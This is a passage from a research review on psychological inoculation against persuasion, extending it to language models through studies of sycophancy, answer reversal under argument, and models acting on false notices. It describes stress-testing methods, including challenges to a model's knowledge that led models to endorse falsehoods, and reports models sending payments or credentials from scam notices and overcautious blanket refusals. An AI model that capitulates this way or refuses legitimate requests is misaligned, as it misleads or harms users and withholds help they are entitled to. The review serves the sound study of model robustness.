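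Boosters allow a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the last video experiment, some people saw the original video again. Others saw a threat booster, which used emotional music and warned of manipulation online without explaining how it works. Still others saw a memory booster, which repeated the explanation without the music or the warning. After 29 days, people who had seen the memory booster had nearly twice the advantage of those with no booster, while the threat booster added almost nothing.

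The threat booster video did not make people more motivated than those who saw no booster (*d* = 0.02), so its failure does not show whether more motivation would have made the protection last longer. Maertens and colleagues still count that failure as further evidence for memory, though they partly acknowledge the problem, noting that a warning on its own gives people nothing to think through.

The booster results also pose a problem for the memory account, because boosters improved recall more reliably than they improved resistance. Seeing the original video again improved recall slightly more than the memory booster did, by 0.66 questions against 0.54. If recall produced the protection, the repeated video should have helped at least as much as the memory booster. Instead, people who saw it twice were hardly better at spotting manipulative posts than people who saw it once. Perhaps a second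 explanation in a new form teaches people something that a repetition does not, and the recall test misses it. Repeating the text clearly improved recall (*d* = 0.74), but its extra effect on resistance was only 0.19 and not significant.

All these results come from people who stayed in the experiments, and between 47 and 60 per cent of participants had dropped out by the last test in the text, game and final video experiments. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which reduces the risk of a biased comparison, but people who return for a third survey may pay more attention to a 30-second video than most viewers do. Maertens and colleagues warn against taking the vaccine comparison too literally, because psychological inoculation protects people less than a medical vaccine does and wears off sooner.

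### Does protection grow before it fades?

Maertens and colleagues doubt McGuire's 1962 finding that protection against new arguments rises before it falls. In their experiments, the effect fell fastest at the start, like the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885. They suspect that the idea of an initial rise survived only because few large studies had looked for it.

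Their data do not settle this. In the text and game experiments, the first test after the immediate one came eight or nine days later, and the shortest delay in any of the five experiments was four days, so a rise that peaked on the second day could have faded before anyone measured it. The text experiment also used the same petition that the treatment had refuted, and McGuire expected no rise in that case. An experiment could decide between the competing explanations by using new arguments against the same belief and testing separate groups immediately and on each of the next few days.

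The memory account and the classic account partly answer different questions. Memory can explain why protection lasts as long as it does. It has more trouble explaining why McGuire's students resisted arguments they had never seen refuted, unless they remembered something more general, such as that people who attack this belief tend to argue badly. Papageorgis and McGuire's students found new attacks less credible, which would fit that explanation.

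### A skill for recognising tricks

The third explanation, that people learn to recognise a type of manipulation, fits games and technique videos best. Its distinctive predictions are that this skill should carry over to new topics, improve with practice and feedback, and outlast people's memory of the lesson's details, much as people can still spell a word after forgetting who taught them.

The video experiments support the first of these predictions. The researchers prepared a manipulative and a neutral version of written posts on a range of news stories. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so they could not tell from the topic which version it was. People who had watched the video distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones better than the control group did. Inoculation researchers call this spread of protection across topics cross-protection, a term they also use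 for protection that spreads from one attitude to a related one. The small gains from the feedback exercises in *Bad News* support the prediction about practice.

The evidence is less favourable for the third prediction, that if people had acquired a durable skill, their performance would not depend much on how well they remembered the treatment. Memory predicted performance in every format. However, the recall test cannot separate memory of the video from understanding of its lesson. Besides questions about examples, it asked whether the video had covered things like fear and outrage, which someone who had grasped the technique could work out. The test was also rough. Its internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to its questions agree, was 0.57 for the video in the last experiment, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want.

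If inoculation teaches a skill, broad lessons should also work better than narrow ones, at least when the attacks vary. In 2013, however, Banas and Miller found that refuting specific facts protected people against conspiracy propaganda better than teaching them about faulty logic. Maertens and colleagues suggest that facts are easier to remember and that the matching attack is easier to recognise, which would explain why the effect of their text lasted longer than that of their game. But the text and the game also differed in topic, format and outcome. In 2021, Basol and colleagues compared a text and a game that both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster.

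### Where the theory's predictions stand

McGuire's theory makes some predictions that simpler explanations, such as remembering an answer, do not. These matter most to anyone who wants to know whether inoculation is a distinct process:

- Refuting an attack protects a belief better than giving reasons for it. This has held up in McGuire's experiments, in the replication and in the meta-analysis, although Pryor and Steinfatt found no difference for beliefs that people knew to be in dispute.
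- Protection covers arguments that the treatment did not refute. The meta-analysis supports this. McGuire's single-session experiment does not, and memory of a general lesson could also produce it.
- More threat produces more resistance. Banas and Rains found no such pattern. A threshold remains possible, and motivational threat does better than the older measure, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational.
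- Counterarguing carries the effect. Inoculated people do seem to think and talk more about the issue, but nobody has shown that this is why they resist.
- Protection against new arguments grows for a few days before it declines. McGuire found this in 1962, the meta-analysis did not, and Maertens and colleagues tested too late to see it.
- Warning people again renews their protection. The one direct test of a warning without an explanation found almost no benefit, but the warning had not made people more motivated either.

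## Can a language model be persuaded, and does it have beliefs to defend?

Every explanation of inoculation in people assumes a person who believes something and could be talked out of it. A language model may not fit this description. Models do change their answers during arguments, sometimes very easily, and researchers have measured how often. But an answer can also change for reasons other than persuasion.

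### Why an answer changes

Suppose a model says that Madrid is the capital of Spain and, a few messages later, that Barcelona is. Several things might have happened in between:

- The user argued for Barcelona without any real evidence, and the model's answer reversed. This is persuasion, the case that inoculation should prevent.
- The user insisted on Barcelona, or seemed hurt by the correction, and the model went along with it. Researchers call this sycophancy.
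- The user pasted in a document that names Barcelona, and the model followed the document instead of what it had learned in training.

A model can also change its answer for a good reason. If it first said Barcelona and the user corrected it, we would want it to switch to Madrid. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, therefore test models with valid corrections as well as misleading arguments.

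Sycophancy probably comes from training. Developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and the raters seem to have preferred answers that agreed with them. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of medical requests, found that models did not reliably resist requests for illogical content even when they had the knowledge to recognize the flaw. Refuting a false argument in advance may not help in such a case, because the model's knowledge is intact and no argument changed its answer.

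Users often want a model to follow the document they give it. Someone who pastes in this year's price list needs answers from that list, even if the model learned different prices in training. So a model that accepts a false document is misapplying a behavior that is often useful.

### Jonah, Noah and the hidden question

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, designed the test that later researchers have built on. They took 1,500 simple factual questions that GPT-4 could answer and had GPT-4 write arguments for a wrong answer to each. One question was who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The right answer is Jonah, but GPT-4 argued for Noah. In one argument, it claimed that the only whale able to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time. It attributed another to a supposed expert in biblical languages.

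In each conversation the researchers stated the wrong answer and then sent up to three messages supporting it. Many of the model's replies were sycophantic, so they weren't a reliable sign of whether it had changed its answer. After every turn, the researchers asked the original multiple-choice question again and left this exchange out of the conversation that the model saw next. They defined the model's "belief" as its answer to that question.

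After four turns, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly at the start. The figure was 50.1 per cent for ChatGPT and 78.2 per cent for the weakest model, a small version of Llama 2. Appeals to logic and facts were the most effective in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Simply repeating the false claim hardly affected GPT-4. All of these models are now obsolete, but the ranking suggested that the problem might shrink as models improved.

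The whale argument contains invented facts, and a model without a search tool cannot check them. If we count every change of answer as a failure, we assume that the model should have trusted its training over the user's new information. That assumption is right in the Jonah case, but a model that always followed it could never learn from a user.

The hidden question keeps the model's polite reply out of the measurement, but the false claims are still in the prompt when the model answers, so a sycophantic model may give the user's preferred answer there too. In a fresh conversation, the model would presumably say Jonah again.

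### Six models and four rounds of argument

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, applied a similar procedure to six more recent models. They used 420 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, 368 about medical research and 448 that asked whether a text was hateful. To exclude doubtful cases, they kept only questions on which GPT-4o assigned its answer a probability of at least 95 per cent.

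GPT-4o also wrote the persuasive messages. After each of up to four rounds, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no", and recorded whichever answer the model gave the higher probability as its first token. This check can detect a model that rejects the argument in its reply but has switched its answer. Robustness is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model's correct answer became wrong within the four rounds. The table gives the results for the basic version of the test, which used the same four kinds of message as Xu and colleagues.

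| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The number after the hyphen, or after "Mistral", is the model's size in billions of weights. A single wrong answer in four checks counts as a loss, so a model that tossed a coin each time would keep its answer on about 6 per cent of questions. The smallest model kept its answer even less often, and 82.5 per cent of its changes came in the first round.

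The models were worst at defending their answers to medical questions, with an average robustness of 18 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for general knowledge. Huang and colleagues don't establish why. The models may know less about the findings of individual medical studies, which would make them easier to persuade with a fabricated argument.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 72-billion-weight Qwen did worse than the 7-billion one by 16.8 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may become more agreeable because they get more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer wants. But most of the gap comes from the hate-speech texts, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and the larger Qwen did slightly better on general knowledge. The two models were also run on different systems, so size was not the only difference.

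Huang and colleagues then varied the persuasion. They added a note to some messages saying that the speaker was a supervisor or "one of us", made others more polite or included statistics, and in some cases instructed the model to have a trait such as low self-esteem. The low self-esteem instruction reduced GPT-4o-mini's robustness by 19.2 points on average. The supervisor note raised Mistral's robustness on general knowledge from 8.9 to 27.4 per cent, although authority often makes a message more persuasive to people. These results give no general rule for models. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tried eleven strategies on four older models and also found none that worked best in every case.

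McGuire measured how far beliefs fell without any attack, and research on models needs the same kind of comparison. Huang and colleagues compare persuasive strategies only with one another, not with four rounds of harmless conversation, so some of the changed answers may reflect instability rather than persuasion. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) supports this concern. It measured whether a changed stance on a controversial claim survived eight unrelated interactions. Every persuasion tactic produced more lasting changes than no tactic in GPT and Mistral models, but a Llama model had its highest rate of lasting change when the researchers used no tactic.

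### Asking the model how sure it is

Psychologists have found that people resist persuasion better when they are clear about their attitude and sure it is correct. Expressing an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it. Huang and colleagues tested whether something similar works for models by asking them to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer.

In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the models became less robust on average. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points across all conditions, and the larger Qwen lost between 6 and 25 points in every condition. But Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral, two of the weakest models in the original test, often improved. Mistral gained 36.3 points on general knowledge in the basic version. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking for confidence increases vulnerability, which holds for the stronger models but not for all six.

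When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence had usually fallen round by round, from an average of 4.2 at the start. Answers that began with lower confidence were also easier to change, much as people are easier to mislead about things they are unsure of. These results don't explain why asking for the score did harm. Perhaps producing the number brought out uncertainty that otherwise had no effect on the answer, or the extra task interfered with answering. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the score is only loosely connected to whatever keeps an answer stable, so stating it would not strengthen the answer.

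The researchers also tried fine-tuning the models to resist, with very uneven results.

### False advice in a doctor's note

In February 2026 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *The Lancet Digital Health*, this time of how models respond to false medical claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, while Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. For the false claims, physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, selected 140 health myths from online forums, and checked a set of invented clinical cases.

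For each claim, the researchers gave the model a neutral prompt and ten others that added a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, and recorded how often it accepted the claim. This differs somewhat from how Xu and colleagues measured persuasion, which was by whether the model abandoned an earlier answer. The neutral prompts mostly test whether a model will follow a false document.

With neutral prompts, the models accepted the false claim about 32 per cent of the time. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1 per cent for discharge notes and 8.9 per cent for the forum myths. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded in the Mount Sinai press release that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its correctness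 does.

The gap between 46 and 9 per cent is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it appears, because the notes and the forum posts contained different claims. The forum myths included rectal garlic as a treatment, which is easier to reject than advice about cold milk. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have to write the same claim in both styles.

Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim. The appeal to popularity reduced acceptance from about a third of prompts to about an eighth. Only two fallacies raised acceptance overall, and only slightly, to 35 per cent for an endorsement by a senior clinician and 34 per cent for a slippery-slope warning about ignoring the advice.

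The physician Henry Miller, writing for Science-Based Medicine, explains that models have learned to strongly associate phrases like "everyone knows" with bad reasoning. Their training data includes many texts that criticise such phrases, so adding one to a false claim may make the claim easier to spot. If so, the effect resembles what technique-based inoculation aims for in people, although nobody set out to teach it to the models. An endorsement from an experienced doctor also accompanies a great deal of sound advice, which may be why it didn't make the models warier.

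But the models may have become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, every prompt in the study contained misinformation, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. One model, MediPhi, came close by refusing to answer almost all of the prompts. When asked whether a text contained a fallacy, models wrongly flagged up to 62 per cent of the neutral prompts. The reanalysis of the *Bad News* game raised the same problem, and the solution is again to include true claims in the test.

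The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In Miller's examples, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the fallacy prompt asks whether the model considers it medically correct. A model that tends to answer "no" would accept a false claim in the neutral version and reject it in the fallacy version. That tendency can't explain the whole pattern, since the two fallacies that raised acceptance presumably used similar questions, but it could make the other eight look more protective than they are.

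Size mattered more in this study than in Huang and colleagues' test. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 per cent of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25 per cent. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent. There were exceptions, and models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones. The two studies are compatible, since one measures a single judgement in 20 models, and the other measures how well six models hold up under repeated argument.

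### Do newer models hold out?

Most published tests use models that are at least a year or two old, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no frontier models. The best evidence on more recent systems comes from *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), which compares eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

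Sokol and colleagues began each conversation with one of five false statements: the Earth is flat, evolution is false, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, or 2 + 2 = 5. Every model initially rejected the statement. They then applied a sequence of 20 challenges, none of which included evidence about the claim itself. Some appealed to friendship or trust. Others questioned whether a language model can know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still rejecting the statement.

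All the 2025 models gave way, typically within three to eight turns. A DeepSeek model wrote that the Earth was flat after the user urged it to put down its training data "like a shield". Some of the 2026 models resisted appeals to friendship and kept their answers even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They were more vulnerable to arguments about their own knowledge. A model usually accepted first that its confidence was only a product of statistics in its training data, then that this applied to facts about the world, and finally withdrew its original answer. The researchers found a similar sequence for every model.

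Sokol and colleagues ran each sequence five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of the five runs. With 20 turns, that allows 100 replies for each statement, and a single lapse is enough to show that the model can give way. A developer therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a model gives way, how many users would succeed, or how much the newer models improved.

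The newest models in any of these studies date from February 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Sokol and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, describes training data aimed specifically at sycophancy when users push back. It is still unclear whether such training would protect a model against arguments about its own knowledge.

### Is a stable answer an attitude?

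Stated beliefs are enough to measure persuasion, but not to apply inoculation theory, which attributes resistance to a person's wish to keep a belief once they see that it is vulnerable.

Sokol and colleagues argue for a modest, functional notion of belief, in which a model believes a statement if it endorses it, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, as models do. Earlier research they review found that modern models also answer fairly consistently when researchers reword or translate questions on simple factual topics, though less so on controversial ones. Changing one answer can also change others, much as people draw out the consequences of what they believe. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, for example, it described the horizon as an edge and the sun as circling overhead like a lamp.

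However, the same output could come from a model that is pretending as a novelist does, or following an instruction, or reasoning from a supposition. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded openly accommodating replies, but they acknowledge that these steps can't rule out pretence that a model doesn't signal.

Ju and colleagues' results suggest that the changes were shallow. When they rephrased the question after a successful persuasion, models gave the new false answer much less consistently. We would expect someone who really believed that the poet Eugen Roth worked in Paris and not Munich to say so however we phrased the question. The models' answers about related facts mostly stayed correct, which suggests that persuasion did little damage to their other knowledge, but also that the new answer had few connections to anything else. People's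 answers also depend on wording, so the evidence counts against the model having a new belief but doesn't settle whether it had an old one.

The stable answer that the model started with is a better candidate for an attitude. It returns in every new conversation, so it lasts longer than most human opinions and fits the textbook definition of an attitude as a relatively enduring evaluation. But we lack evidence that the model has any stake in the answer. People protect some beliefs because their identity or their understanding of the world depends on them, and will make up poor reasons rather than give them up. When the models in Sokol and colleagues' test ran out of replies, they withdrew the answer, whereas a person might have admitted that she couldn't answer the argument but maintained that two and two still made four.

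That contrast is partly a guess, because Sokol and colleagues did not test any people. They propose checking whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes when the model gives way. If the representation stays the same, the model is more likely to be accommodating the user than changing its mind.

### Does a model have truisms?

Nearly everyone agreed with McGuire's truisms, and hardly anyone had practice defending them. A well-learned fact in a language model clearly has something like the first property. Whether it has the second depends on the training data, which includes plenty of opposition to famous facts. The web contains flat-Earth arguments, claims that the Moon landing was a hoax, and long refutations of both.

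The models' behaviour fits this history. Before giving way, the models in Sokol and colleagues' test readily produced evidence for their answers, whereas McGuire's students had little to say in defence of their truisms. Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat even basic facts as people treat contested claims, defending them with reasons until the reasons run out.

The arguments that worked on the newer models, however, questioned whether a language model is entitled to be sure of anything, rather than disputing the shape of the Earth. Training data may contain fewer good replies to that question, so models could be as poorly prepared to defend their right to assert a fact as people are to defend a truism, even when the models can defend the fact itself. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why appeals to friendship worked on the 2025 models.

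Omar and colleagues found that models rejected most of the health myths that circulate on forums, which many people have publicly debunked. The models accepted almost half of the false recommendations that physicians had just made up, which nobody had refuted. We would expect this pattern if training on refuted claims works like inoculation, but we would expect it equally if the myths were just less plausible.

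Sokol and colleagues separate certainty from centrality, meaning how much else would have to change if a belief turned out to be false. This distinction also explains how their test differs from a test of truisms. If 2 + 2 = 4 were false, the rest of arithmetic would have to change, but someone who stops brushing after lunch has to revise very little. McGuire expected belief in his truisms to collapse under attack, and it did. A model that abandons a confident but peripheral answer is therefore behaving rather like his students, and its behavior seems unlike a person's only when it abandons a central one.

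A closer test of whether models have truisms would use facts that a model states with equal confidence but that differ in how often they are disputed in its training text. If lack of exposure to counterarguments makes beliefs fragile, it should be easier to persuade the model to abandon the rarely disputed facts. Researchers would need to search the training text to choose the facts, which is possible only for models whose developers have published it. The facts would also have to appear about equally often in the text, since a model may know a rarely disputed fact poorly because few people have written about it.

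## Does a warning or a refuted example in the prompt protect a model?

An inoculation message for people is text, so the simplest way to try one on a language model is to put it in the prompt before the falsehood. Researchers can then give some recipients a warning, others a refuted example and others something irrelevant, as McGuire did, and compare how each group responds to the same attack. One model can serve as all the groups because it starts fresh in every conversation.

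### A warning about false documents

Xu and colleagues, who argued with models about Jonah and the whale, found that models were harder to mislead when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation, included a warning. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on six models in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, using the questions Xu and colleagues had collected. They gave each model a document that argued for a wrong answer and counted how often the model switched to that answer on questions it had got right without the document.

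The warning instructed the model to "choose the option based on your own knowledge" if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. On one set of questions, this lowered the rate of adopted errors by 69.1 points for GPT-4o and 20.1 points for GPT-4o mini. The paper's text gives these as percentage points, but the chart beside it shows percentage changes, so the absolute drops may be smaller. The rate hardly changed for four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

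Han and colleagues suggest that the GPT models follow system prompts more strictly. Their main experiment suggests a related reason. Before instruction-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, all four open models were most easily misled by a document presented as the assistant's own earlier message. Afterwards, three of the four were most easily misled by a document from the user. A warning in the system prompt therefore has to counteract a trained tendency to rely on what the user supplies.

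We can learn little about inoculation from this experiment. The sentence forewarns the model but also tells it what to do with a doubtful document. In addition, every document was false, so a model that ignored all documents would have scored perfectly. The Instagram poll had the same weakness, since it contained no honest headlines.

### False notices and simulated tools

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem and measured actions as well as answers. They cite McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) as the source of their treatments. Their models could use tools, meaning that a program carries out an action when the model writes a command in a fixed format. The four simulated tools were for submitting a web form, sending a payment, sending a message and adding a calendar event.

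The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write 196 false notices that asked the reader to do something. Of these, 79 asked for payments or credentials, such as a one-time bank code, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed date, place or procedure. Each false notice had a legitimate counterpart from the same fictional organisation.

In the main version of the test, the model first rated how credible a notice was on a seven-point scale. Then, in the same conversation, the user asked for the action the notice called for and supplied the details. The researchers counted a harmful action if the model wrote a complete command containing the harmful content, such as the bank code. They also counted correct actions on the legitimate notices, because an assistant that refuses everything would avoid harmful actions but be useless.

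Before the notice, some conversations included one of these messages:

- a forewarning of 44 words, which said that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee demands are common in fraud and that the model might see one;
- a prebunk of about 200 words, containing a warning, a misleading example written like a news report, and a refutation;
- a similar prebunk whose example was written like the false notices, addressing the reader and asking for an action;
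- an unrelated text of 196 words, to check whether any effect came simply from a longer prompt.

None of the examples came from the notices used in the test. In the terms used for McGuire's experiments, the prebunks were refutational-different defences.

The table gives the percentage of notices on which each model acted. All the figures come from conversations that included the rating.

| Model | Harmful: no message | Harmful: unrelated text | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: prebunk, report style | Harmful: prebunk, notice style | Legitimate: no message | Legitimate: forewarning |
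|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 74 | 53 | 62 | 63 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 87 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 73 | 52 | 56 | 57 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29 | 29 | 7 | 16 | 11 | 89 | 48 |

The forewarning reduced harmful actions by a statistically significant 8 to 21 points in four of the five models, compared with the unrelated text. The fifth, Qwen3-14B, acted on almost every notice regardless of what it had read first. The result is weakest for Gemma-2-9B, where half of the 8-point reduction arose because the unrelated text slightly increased harmful actions.

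Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning in any model, even when the prebunk's example had the same format as the attack. On Llama the forewarning was significantly better than both prebunks, and on Gemini it was better than the report-style one. So the prebunks' extra 150 words, which contained the refuted example central to inoculation, added no protection beyond the forewarning's.

### Fewer harmful actions, and fewer legitimate ones

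The forewarning cut harmful actions by Gemini-3.6-Flash, the only commercial model of the five, from 29 to 7 per cent, but it also cut legitimate actions from 89 to 48 per cent. At these rates, if the model handled 100 notices for a user and 5 were false, the forewarning would prevent about one harmful action and block about 39 legitimate ones. That might still be a good trade where money or passwords are involved, because a user whose request is blocked may only need to send a second message.

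We can separate better judgement from greater reluctance by applying the d′ formula from signal detection theory, with a legitimate action as a hit and a harmful action as a false alarm. Gemini's d′ falls from 1.78 without a message to 1.43 with the forewarning, and Llama's falls from 1.08 to 0.70. By this measure both models acted less often but were no better at choosing when to act, and perhaps worse. (The other three models carried out nearly all the legitimate requests, and d′ is unreliable for rates so close to 100 per cent.)

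The results for the two kinds of notice suggest why. Gemini refused every false request for credentials or payment even without a warning, so all of its improvement came from the logistics notices, where harmful actions fell from 48 to 12 per cent. A model cannot tell from the text alone whether a fictional office has changed its procedure. A model that declines more of these requests will avoid more of the false ones, but it is also likely to refuse genuine ones, which look much the same.

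The forewarning also included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." None of the four tools could look anything up, so a model that followed this instruction had to refer true notices as well as false ones back to the user. This explains some of the lost legitimate actions. With a search tool or a list of official contacts, the same warning might have prevented far fewer of them.

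The forewarning worked best on Gemma-2-27B. The model's rate of harmful actions on credential and payment notices fell from 34 to 6 per cent, and it still carried out 92 per cent of legitimate requests.

### Acting on a notice the model has called untrustworthy

Psychologists usually measure resistance by asking people what they believe, on the assumption that belief affects behaviour. Kanaan and colleagues could check that link for each notice, because they had both a rating and an action from the same conversation. Without a protective message, Llama acted on 63 per cent of the false notices that it had rated 3 or lower out of 7, Gemma-2-9B on 73 per cent, Qwen3-14B on 99 per cent, Gemma-2-27B on 67 per cent and Gemini on 27 per cent.

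In four of the models, action was more likely with each extra rating point, but most of that link came from the difference between the two kinds of notice. Among the logistics notices alone, the four open models acted 93 to 99 per cent of the time, and the rating did not predict which ones they acted on. Gemini gave these notices an average rating of only 1.70 and acted on 48 per cent of them.

To find what was driving the actions, the researchers first changed the user's request. The user now only forwarded the message, listed the details that a tool would need, and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54 per cent of their previous level, and among distrusted notices they fell from 67 to 27 per cent. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. So the direct request accounts for much, but not all, of the gap between rating and action.

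Next they kept the request the same but made the notices look more like scams by adding spelling mistakes, a generic greeting and urgent capitals. The average rating fell by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Models still acted on 64.6 per cent of the rewritten notices that they themselves had rated 1 or 2.

The models did not necessarily contradict themselves. A human assistant might think that a letter looks suspicious and still send the form, because the decision is the employer's. The scoring may also make the behaviour look worse than it was, since it did not distinguish a model that submitted the form silently from one that submitted it and warned the user. The user had also explicitly asked for something that nobody could check in the logistics cases.

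However, a treatment that lowers a model's ratings may leave its actions unchanged. The forewarning and both prebunks made all five models' ratings better at separating false notices from legitimate ones. AUC, the measure used in the reanalysis of the *Bad News* game, rose by 0.02 to 0.20. Qwen3-14B's ratings improved too, but it still acted on nearly every notice.

The gap also appears with real attacks. Kanaan and colleagues adapted 204 of them from fact-checked false claims and scam text messages, and the models acted on these about as often as on invented notices.

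### Asking for a rating is itself a treatment

When the researchers left out the rating and went straight to the request, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points (95 per cent interval 13 to 18). Gemma-2-27B's rate rose from 72 to 97 per cent and Gemini's from 29 to 48. The increase averaged 27 points for credential and payment notices and 7 points for logistics.

A question about credibility can have this effect because a model's answer becomes part of its prompt. When the request arrives, the model responds to a prompt that already contains a low rating for the notice. The question also hints that the notice may be untrustworthy, which makes it a small, unintended forewarning. Maertens and colleagues found a comparable effect in people, for whom an early test helped the effect of an inoculation last.

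One further condition supports the first explanation. When the researchers repeated the model's own rating to it before the request, harmful actions fell by another 16 points on average, about as much as with the forewarning. On Gemma-2-9B, this reminder cut harmful actions to 56 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the forewarning. The reminder contains no new information about the notice and no refutation.

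Questions like this don't always help. Huang and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested became easier to persuade when they had to state their confidence in each answer. The results may be opposite because that question was about the model's own answer, while this one was about someone else's message.

The "no message" column in the table is therefore not really untreated, because the rating already has a benefit and the forewarning adds to it. Kanaan and colleagues report the forewarning's benefit only for conversations that began with a rating, but users rarely ask an assistant to rate a message before acting on it. In ordinary use, the warning might help more, because there is more harm left to prevent, or less, because no low rating reinforces it.

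### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A separate experiment in *Beyond Belief* measured only ratings. Three models, two of them from the main test, rated 250 texts written by language models and 250 genuine items based on guidance from public agencies. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, and then the change in response bias. A positive change means more suspicion. In the rows with an example, the model also read the warning.

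| Message | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .755 | .672 | .726 |
| Warning only | .816, +0.09 | .713, +0.14 | .750, +0.35 |
| Unrelated message | .679, +0.14 | .671, +0.28 | .710, +0.37 |
| Warning and a fact-checked false claim | .827, −0.02 | .675, −0.28 | .707, +0.04 |
| Warning and a generated example | .683, +0.12 | .674, +0.31 | .759, +0.38 |
| General advice to be sceptical | .789, 0.00 | .672, −0.04 | .821, +1.36 |

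Most messages changed the models' suspicion more than their ability to separate the two kinds of text. On Llama, the generated example shifted the model 0.31 towards suspicion and barely changed the AUC. The unrelated message produced nearly the same shift, so the shift had little to do with the example. On Gemma, the generated example made the model worse at separating the two kinds of text. Only the bare warning raised the AUC in all three models, and the rise on GPT-OSS-20B was too small to count as reliable.

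Two annotators checked 150 of the experiment's generated texts and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. This seriously limits the experiment, because its AUC measures how well a model separates generated text from official guidance, not how well it detects falsehoods. A treatment that lowered the ratings of the generated texts was therefore often lowering the ratings of true statements.

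The same experiment included a rough equivalent of McGuire's refutational-same condition, a diagnostic in which the example nearly copied the test texts. The gap between the ratings of genuine and generated items grew from 0.38 to 0.61 points on Llama and from 0.62 to 1.03 on GPT-OSS-20B, but did not grow on Gemma. The researchers treat this as contamination to avoid, which is reasonable for their purpose. In McGuire's terms, the result suggests that an example can help when the attack closely resembles it, but that the benefit mostly does not extend to other attacks. Apart from the near-copies, examples from the topic under test worked about as well as examples from other topics.

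### Intent-based inoculation

A much more elaborate prompt gave better results on a different task. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, asked whether models could tell disinformation from credible articles and posts. With professional fact-checkers, they built a collection of 1,600 English news articles, called MALINT, and labelled 584 of them as disinformation. They also labelled what the disinformation was for, using five kinds of malicious intent:

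- undermining public institutions;
- changing political views;
- undermining international organisations and alliances;
- promoting social stereotypes and antagonism;
- promoting anti-scientific views.

Their treatment, intent-based inoculation, uses two prompts. In the first, the model receives the text and definitions of the five intents, and writes yes or no for each, with a reason. In the second, it receives the same text, a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and its own analysis from the first prompt. It then classifies the text as disinformation or not. Modzelewski and colleagues call the warning the threat and the analysis the refutational pre-emption, after the two parts of an inoculation message.

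They tested five models, all of which newer versions have since replaced, with and without the treatment. They also varied the instructions for the decision itself. One version gave plain instructions, another asked the model to think step by step, and the most detailed asked for specific kinds of reasoning, such as drawing deductions and considering context. The outcome was the F1 score, calculated as:

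F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

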